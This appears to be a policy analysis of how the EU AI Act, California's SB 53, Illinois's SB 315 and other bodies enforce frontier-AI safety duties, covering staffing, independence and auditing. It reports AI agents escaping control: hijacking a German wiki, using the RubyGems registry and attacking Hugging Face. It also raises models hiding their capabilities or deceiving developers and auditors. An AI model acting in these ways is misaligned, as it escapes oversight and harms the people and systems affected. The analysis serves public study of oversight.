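News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters for the Commission's confirmation that it had received a report, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* quotes Regnier as saying only that the Commission had received "an incident report", so the conflict may come from confusion about which incident he meant.

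RubyGems is the best test of how far the reporting duty reaches. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegations. If OpenAI's account is right, it is hard to see how the events meet the act's definition of a serious incident. Some would still want a report because authorities need to hear about a loss of control while it is still harmless. That is sensible policy, but it doesn't fit the act's text very well.

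Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a company about a harmless incident even if the company had no duty to report it. But the Commission has to know about the incident first, and outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed both the wiki and RubyGems incidents. California's reporting duty is slightly broader than the EU's because it covers some deception by a model even when it hurts nobody.

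### Models that have not been released

A provider might also argue that the act doesn't apply to a model it is still testing. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the act defines that as a deliberate trial of an AI system, which doesn't describe an accidental escape very well. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it had never released.

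Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, say the current rules leave Europeans "unprotected" during this phase. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Regnier has said the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

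Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, since the act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The Commission has a reasonable argument once a company sells a model, because the company's duties should then cover how it developed that model. The argument is much weaker for a research model that is never sold. Ordering the company to withdraw such a model from the European market would also achieve nothing, because the model was never on that market.

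### If the Commission does not act

A single enforcer has some benefits. A provider doesn't face 27 national regulators with different readings of Article 55, and a friendly national government can't protect it with a cheap settlement, as South Carolina did for Laidlaw. But if the Commission decides not to pursue a breach, no European counterpart to Bonta can take the case instead. In the United States, Alabama and California both acted over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for the federal government.

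The EU AI Office sent more than 30 information requests in August, its first month of enforcement. This is mildly encouraging, because Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had raised the possibility that the office would save such requests for exceptional cases. However, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute has warned that requests alone are not enough to enforce the AI Act.

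It is less clear whether the Commission would fine an American developer or pull its model from the market. In July it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes risk such a reaction. But a case over a missing safeguard would be harder to defend in public, because the Commission would be risking a trade dispute when no accident had happened.

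## Which enforcers have the staff, expertise and independence to do the job?

The European Commission can demand access to a model, but that achieves little unless its staff know how to test the model and its leaders will act on the results. American enforcers have the same problem. Three criteria make it possible to compare them:

- staff and budget, meaning the technical people who work on frontier models and the money to pay them, not the size of the whole agency;
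- the ability to judge a safety claim, which takes access to the model, people who can test it and, ideally, a record of finding problems that the developer missed;
- independence, which depends on who can fire the office's leaders or direct its cases, who funds it, and how much it relies on developers for access and information.

### Staff and money

In February 2026, Bonta told Reuters that he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", but the article gives no headcount or budget. The best clue to either is still the 2025 estimate of low millions of dollars a year for SB 53. If each employee costs $250,000 with benefits and equipment, $3 million pays for 12 people, some of whom would have to be lawyers.

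The table also includes the UK AI Security Institute as a benchmark for expertise. It is a government body that tests frontier models but can't penalize anyone. Most of the figures date from 2024 or 2025, and the offices may have grown since. "Unconfirmed" does not mean that a number is small or secret.

| Body | Staff | Money | Has it tested frontier models? | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
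| California attorney general's AI program | Unconfirmed | Low millions of dollars a year for SB 53 (2025 estimate) | No known tests | An elected attorney general |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Unconfirmed | Developers pay a share; amount unconfirmed | No known tests; the law takes effect in January 2027 | The governor, through the department's head |
| Federal Trade Commission | About 1,220 in May 2025 for all its work; AI specialists unconfirmed | About $426 million in 2025 for all its work | No known tests | The President |
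| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unconfirmed | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Yes, with developers' consent | The President, through the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 for all its work | Unconfirmed | Yes, but no formal evaluation under the AI Act is public | The European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year | Yes, with developers' consent | British ministers |

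The FTC's headcount overstates its capacity to enforce AI safety duties, because the agency enforces about 80 statutes and most of its employees work on mergers, fraud and privacy. It was also shrinking in 2025, when its chair, Ferguson, told Congress that he planned to reduce the staff to about 1,100. The EU AI Office's headcount is also misleading, because it includes people who fund research and promote European AI companies. The office can buy some outside help, and in 2025 it sought about €9 million worth of technical assistance on risks such as loss of control.

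The British institute's budget was worth roughly $88 million at 2025 exchange rates, nearly nine times what Congress set aside for the American center's predecessor in 2024. The draft federal bill would give the Center $300 million over three years, which would bring its funding close to the British level. The British institute can't penalize developers, and none of the bodies that can is known to have as large a technical team.

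### What the laboratories pay

Governments compete with the companies they regulate to hire AI experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

| Position | Pay in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Top of the main US federal pay scale | $195,200 |
| Senior technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute | Up to £145,000 |
| Research engineers in Anthropic's job advertisements | About $315,000 to $560,000, plus shares |
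| Average OpenAI employee | About $1.5 million in shares, plus salary |

The stock awards of two average OpenAI employees would cost about as much as California expected to spend on enforcing SB 53 in a year. A government can't match that pay, and the British institute hasn't tried to. It pays more than the ordinary civil service, offers early access to unreleased models, and has attracted senior researchers who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An attorney general's office has less to offer a researcher, because most of its work is litigation and it may go months without a case that needs her expertise.

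An office that can't hire experts permanently can pay them for a single case, as prosecutors do with accountants and doctors. This works once there is a lawsuit, but it's less useful for detecting a breach that draws little attention, because someone has to notice the breach before anyone thinks of hiring an expert.

### Could any of them have checked OpenAI's claim?

OpenAI's defense over GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on its claim that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. An office checking that claim would need extensive access to the model, a set of tasks that take a skilled person days, enough computing power to run them many times, and people who could tell whether the model had failed or was hiding what it could do.

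The British and American testing bodies have shown that they can find flaws a developer missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

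Testers can show that a safeguard fails more easily than they can show that a model lacks an ability. One successful attack proves that the safeguard fails, but a hundred failed attempts to get a model to work alone for days might only mean that the testers used the wrong method. In February, a good team might have proved that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy if it did, but no team could have been certain that it didn't.

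Even a well-staffed and well-funded office could be unable to settle the most important disputes. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's June proposal for federal regulation, Khan (2026) points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. These are among the risks that most worry supporters of safety laws.

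But an enforcer doesn't always have to settle them. Bonta could ask OpenAI for the test results and internal messages behind its claim and argue that the company had no reasonable basis for it. A good litigator can do that without running the model. Some breaches take even less expertise to prove. Anyone can see whether a company has published the risk ratings it promised, and an enforcer can identify a missed reporting deadline by comparing dates.

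The staff an enforcer needs therefore depends on the law it enforces. California can do a fair amount with lawyers and a few technical advisers, because SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own promises. The AI Office has the strongest powers of any enforcer here but needs the most expertise to use them.

### The President and the FTC

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended the FTC's legal independence from the President. Since 1914, a statute had let the President remove any of the FTC's five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of those grounds and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

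She relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Court had upheld the same protection after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her, 6-3, and overruled what remained of that precedent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. Roberts had no doubt that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

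According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the firings left the FTC with two commissioners, both Republicans. If they wanted to sue a developer and the President objected, he could fire them. He could also press them to pursue a developer whose owner had criticized him. Even rare interference could affect commissioners' decisions, because they know they can lose their jobs.

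Roberts gave a serious argument for this arrangement. Voters can hold a President responsible for a bad decision about AI, but they can't vote out a protected commissioner. He also wrote that freedom from the President often makes an agency more subservient to Congress rather than more expert. Fixed terms therefore wouldn't necessarily put a regulator above politics. The argument about voters is less persuasive for individual cases, because the public will probably never hear that a President asked an agency to drop an investigation.

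The FTC has continued to investigate despite losing its independence. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, more than three months after the ruling. But a subpoena is a modest step, and several incidents had already made headlines by then. Bringing a costly case that the White House did not want would be a harder test.

*Slaughter* also limits the kind of AI regulator Congress can create. People who want a federal AI regulator often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists it among the agencies whose removal protections are now in doubt. The decision doesn't affect the Under Secretary proposed in H.R. 9925, who would be an ordinary presidential appointee.

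The Court did leave room for bodies that exercise no executive power. Congress could arguably protect from at-will firing the leaders of an institute that only tested models and published the results, but not the leaders of an agency that sued over those results. The ruling doesn't apply to state officials, so New York or California could create a commission whose members the governor couldn't fire at will, if the state's constitution allowed it.

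### Elected attorneys general and companies at home

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois. Neither the President nor the governor can fire California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, so he has more freedom than an FTC commissioner to bring a case they dislike.

An elected attorney general still has to think about voters and donors, and gains more from suing over a well-known attack than from making a company run a test it skipped. That may partly explain why attorneys general have acted mainly after visible accidents. Many later run for governor or the Senate, which gives them a reason to pick famous defendants and announce cases early. These incentives can also help, because a popular cause makes an attorney general harder to intimidate, and by late 2026 AI safety had become popular in both parties.

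California has more to lose than other states if it drives developers away. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state, and the state's budget projections count on revenue from AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta doesn't write the budget, but he would hear from the people who do. Illinois and New York depend less on the frontier developers, so their attorneys general may find it easier to bring a quiet case. Europe has few frontier developers to protect, and its officials worry more about how Washington would react to a fine.

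Other offices in California answer to the governor. One is the Government Operations Agency, which runs the state's new system for AI auditors. Newsom, who pushed for that system, leaves office in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. His successor could speed up the system or let the deadlines slip without changing the law.

### Industry influence

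Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture rarely requires bribery. Officials may hope for a job in the industry later, or hear from companies every day and almost never from the public. In a technical field, they may also have to rely on the companies to tell them what is going on.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of the last problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decades of experience with aircraft, far more than any government has with frontier models, but it lacked the staff to check every part of the design itself and let Boeing's employees do much of the work on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that the FAA had delegated too much and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest.

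AI developers are already helping to design the bodies that would oversee them. OpenAI's June proposal would require a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before a release, but Khan points out that the Center couldn't block the release and that the company could go ahead if the Center missed a deadline. The test would therefore matter only if the Center had enough staff to keep up with every developer. The Center would also develop its methods with the companies it was measuring. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always exposed to influence from "the most technically capable party before it".

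Her point seems right, but a rule against hiring former laboratory employees would keep out many of the best candidates, including some who left because they thought their employer was reckless. Few people know how to test frontier models without having worked at a company that builds them or alongside its staff. It makes more sense to require officials to sell their shares, stay away from cases about a recent employer, and wait before taking a job with a company they investigated.

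The industry also spends money on elections. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A fund of that size could easily spend money on a race for attorney general. The other side also has enthusiastic supporters, but much less money.

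### Auditors in Illinois and California

A state that can't hire enough experts can require developers to hire them. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to pay an independent auditor to check every year whether the developer has complied with the act, including its own safety framework.

Akerman described the rules shortly before the bill became law. The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety and have no shared financial interest with the developer. It gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published only in part. Its report must identify significant departures from the act and recommend improvements, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.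 The auditor can't penalize anyone, but the attorney general can sue over a breach the auditor finds.

These audits could also help other states. A developer generally has one safety framework for the whole country, so if an Illinois auditor found that the developer had skipped a promised test, Bonta could read about it in the published report and investigate under SB 53. Redactions might hide the important part, but he would at least know what to ask for.

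California has rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. AB 1405, one of two bills on the subject that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may do these audits. Newsom later ordered the state to open the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

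Registered auditors must not have an interest in a company that would impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at that company in the past 12 months (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An early version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after an audit. The final version bars this only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the developer as soon as their part in the audit ends (successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

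The auditor gives its report to the company, and the official summary of AB 1405 mentions no duty to publish it or send it to the state. The Government Operations Agency can investigate an auditor that breaks the rules, remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, but it can't use these powers against a dangerous developer.

SB 813 adds a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organization, which must show that it can assess the risks of an AI model and not just a company's paperwork. The company being assessed may pay the organization at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Each organization must report yearly to the state on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any particular company.

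One earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, whose work now goes to the Government Operations Agency. Another would have given a certified developer a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care if its model later hurt someone. This was dangerous because it would have made a lenient certificate very valuable. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

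| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer |
| Who sees the report? | The attorney general, the emergency agency and, with redactions, the public | The developer |
| Who supervises the auditors? | No licensing system yet | The Government Operations Agency |
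| Who can act on a developer's breach? | The attorney general | The attorney general, if he learns of it |

California may go further. On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that would require new legislation and make independent testing mandatory throughout a model's training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His executive order had also suggested placing auditors in the laboratories. They would see much more there, but could grow too close to the people they check. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that examiners it stationed inside banks had often deferred to the banks.

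The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that Illinois was imposing audits before it had standards or "qualified evaluators". Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, pointed to a growing auditing market that includes large accounting firms. These firms are good at checking whether a company followed a procedure, which is much of what SB 315 requires, but they have no special ability to tell whether a model is deceiving its developer. A developer with a vague framework can also pass a compliance audit easily, however skilled the auditor.

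Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the industry can't "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But in both states the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

A randomized trial in India tested how much auditors' independence matters. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the old one.

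The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- engineers returned to some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the rules.

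Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest in the new one, so the improvement came mostly from the incentives rather than from finding better auditors. The factories' pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Gujarat adopted random assignment as its own policy in 2015.

The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or repeat measurements would achieve without the other. But most of the changes require little money and no new science.

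The lesson about incentives applies well to AI. SB 813 forbids a company to make payment depend on the result, but even without such an arrangement, a Gujarat auditor knew that a strict report might lose him the next year's business. An AI auditor would have even more reason to worry. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but there are perhaps a dozen large frontier developers, so losing one client could mean losing a large share of the market.

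That small market also makes the Gujarat system harder to copy, because random assignment works when there are many auditors to draw from. If only four firms can audit a frontier developer and two have recently worked for it, the state has only two to choose from. A central fund would be easier to arrange, since New York will already collect money from developers to cover its own costs.

Repeat measurements would work for only part of an AI audit. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney, and the result should be close to the first. A second AI auditor could rerun a named test on the same version of a model, or check whether a promised safeguard was switched on. But nobody can yet check a model's tendency to deceive by repeating a measurement. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure the pollution and chose to misreport it, while an honest AI auditor may not know the answer. Better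 incentives would therefore help most with clear duties, such as running a named test, and much less with judgments about whether a model is safe.

The factories probably cleaned up because the reports went to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, whereas California's audit reports go to the company. More information may also achieve little if the regulator can't use it. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, which more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants but had little effect on average pollution. The regulator mostly punished extreme violators, which its officials were already good at finding without the extra inspections.

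### One expert agency or several enforcers

The shortage of experts is the best argument for a single agency. Suppose 60 people with the right skills are willing to work for American governments. One agency could form a strong team with all of them, but if the 50 states divided them, each would get about one. A single agency could also learn from every case, interpret the rules consistently for developers, and keep dangerous information, such as details of a model's biological capabilities, in one secure place.

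Khan argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. That seems plausible for testing models. Checking a developer's records is closer to ordinary auditing, and private firms could do it if someone other than the developer chose and paid them.

If there is only one enforcer, a breach goes unpunished when that enforcer fails to act. The agency might be short of staff, too close to the industry, or under orders from a President who wants the developers left alone. *Slaughter* makes such orders more likely for any federal agency. The European Commission is harder for one politician to control, but no other enforcer can step in if it hesitates.

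Suppose each of three enforcers has a 40 percent chance of acting on a quiet breach. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. If all three depend on the same watchdog to report the breach, that chance could be little better than 40 percent. Overlapping enforcers are therefore most useful when they differ in their politics and have separate ways of learning about breaches. California and Illinois have the same party in power, but Illinois will have audit reports that California lacks.

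With several enforcers, a developer could face conflicting orders from courts in different states and several penalties for one mistake. An ambitious attorney general with no technical staff might also bring a bad case and lose it, which would set an unhelpful precedent for other enforcers. These worries are reasonable, but so far there have been too few cases over frontier safety.

Overlap also fails when a company can choose its own supervisor. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it oversaw. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. State attorneys general don't have this weakness, because a developer can't avoid California's law by choosing Florida's.

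A better arrangement would put the scarce experts in one testing body and let several enforcers use its findings. Attorneys general already cooperate on large cases, so they could share evidence and the cost of expert witnesses. The testing body could determine, as far as possible, what a model can do, and each attorney general could then decide whether to sue.

The British institute and the American center rely on voluntary access to developers' models, which developers grant partly because neither body can punish them. If a test could lead to a lawsuit in Alabama, a developer's lawyers might advise the company to stop cooperating. Aviation has a partial solution. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot penalize airlines, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions, though not its factual findings, in lawsuits for damages. Copying that rule would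 protect cooperation but would withhold some of the most useful evidence from enforcers. Alternatively, lawmakers could make access compulsory, as the EU has done, so that the testing body doesn't need the developer's goodwill.
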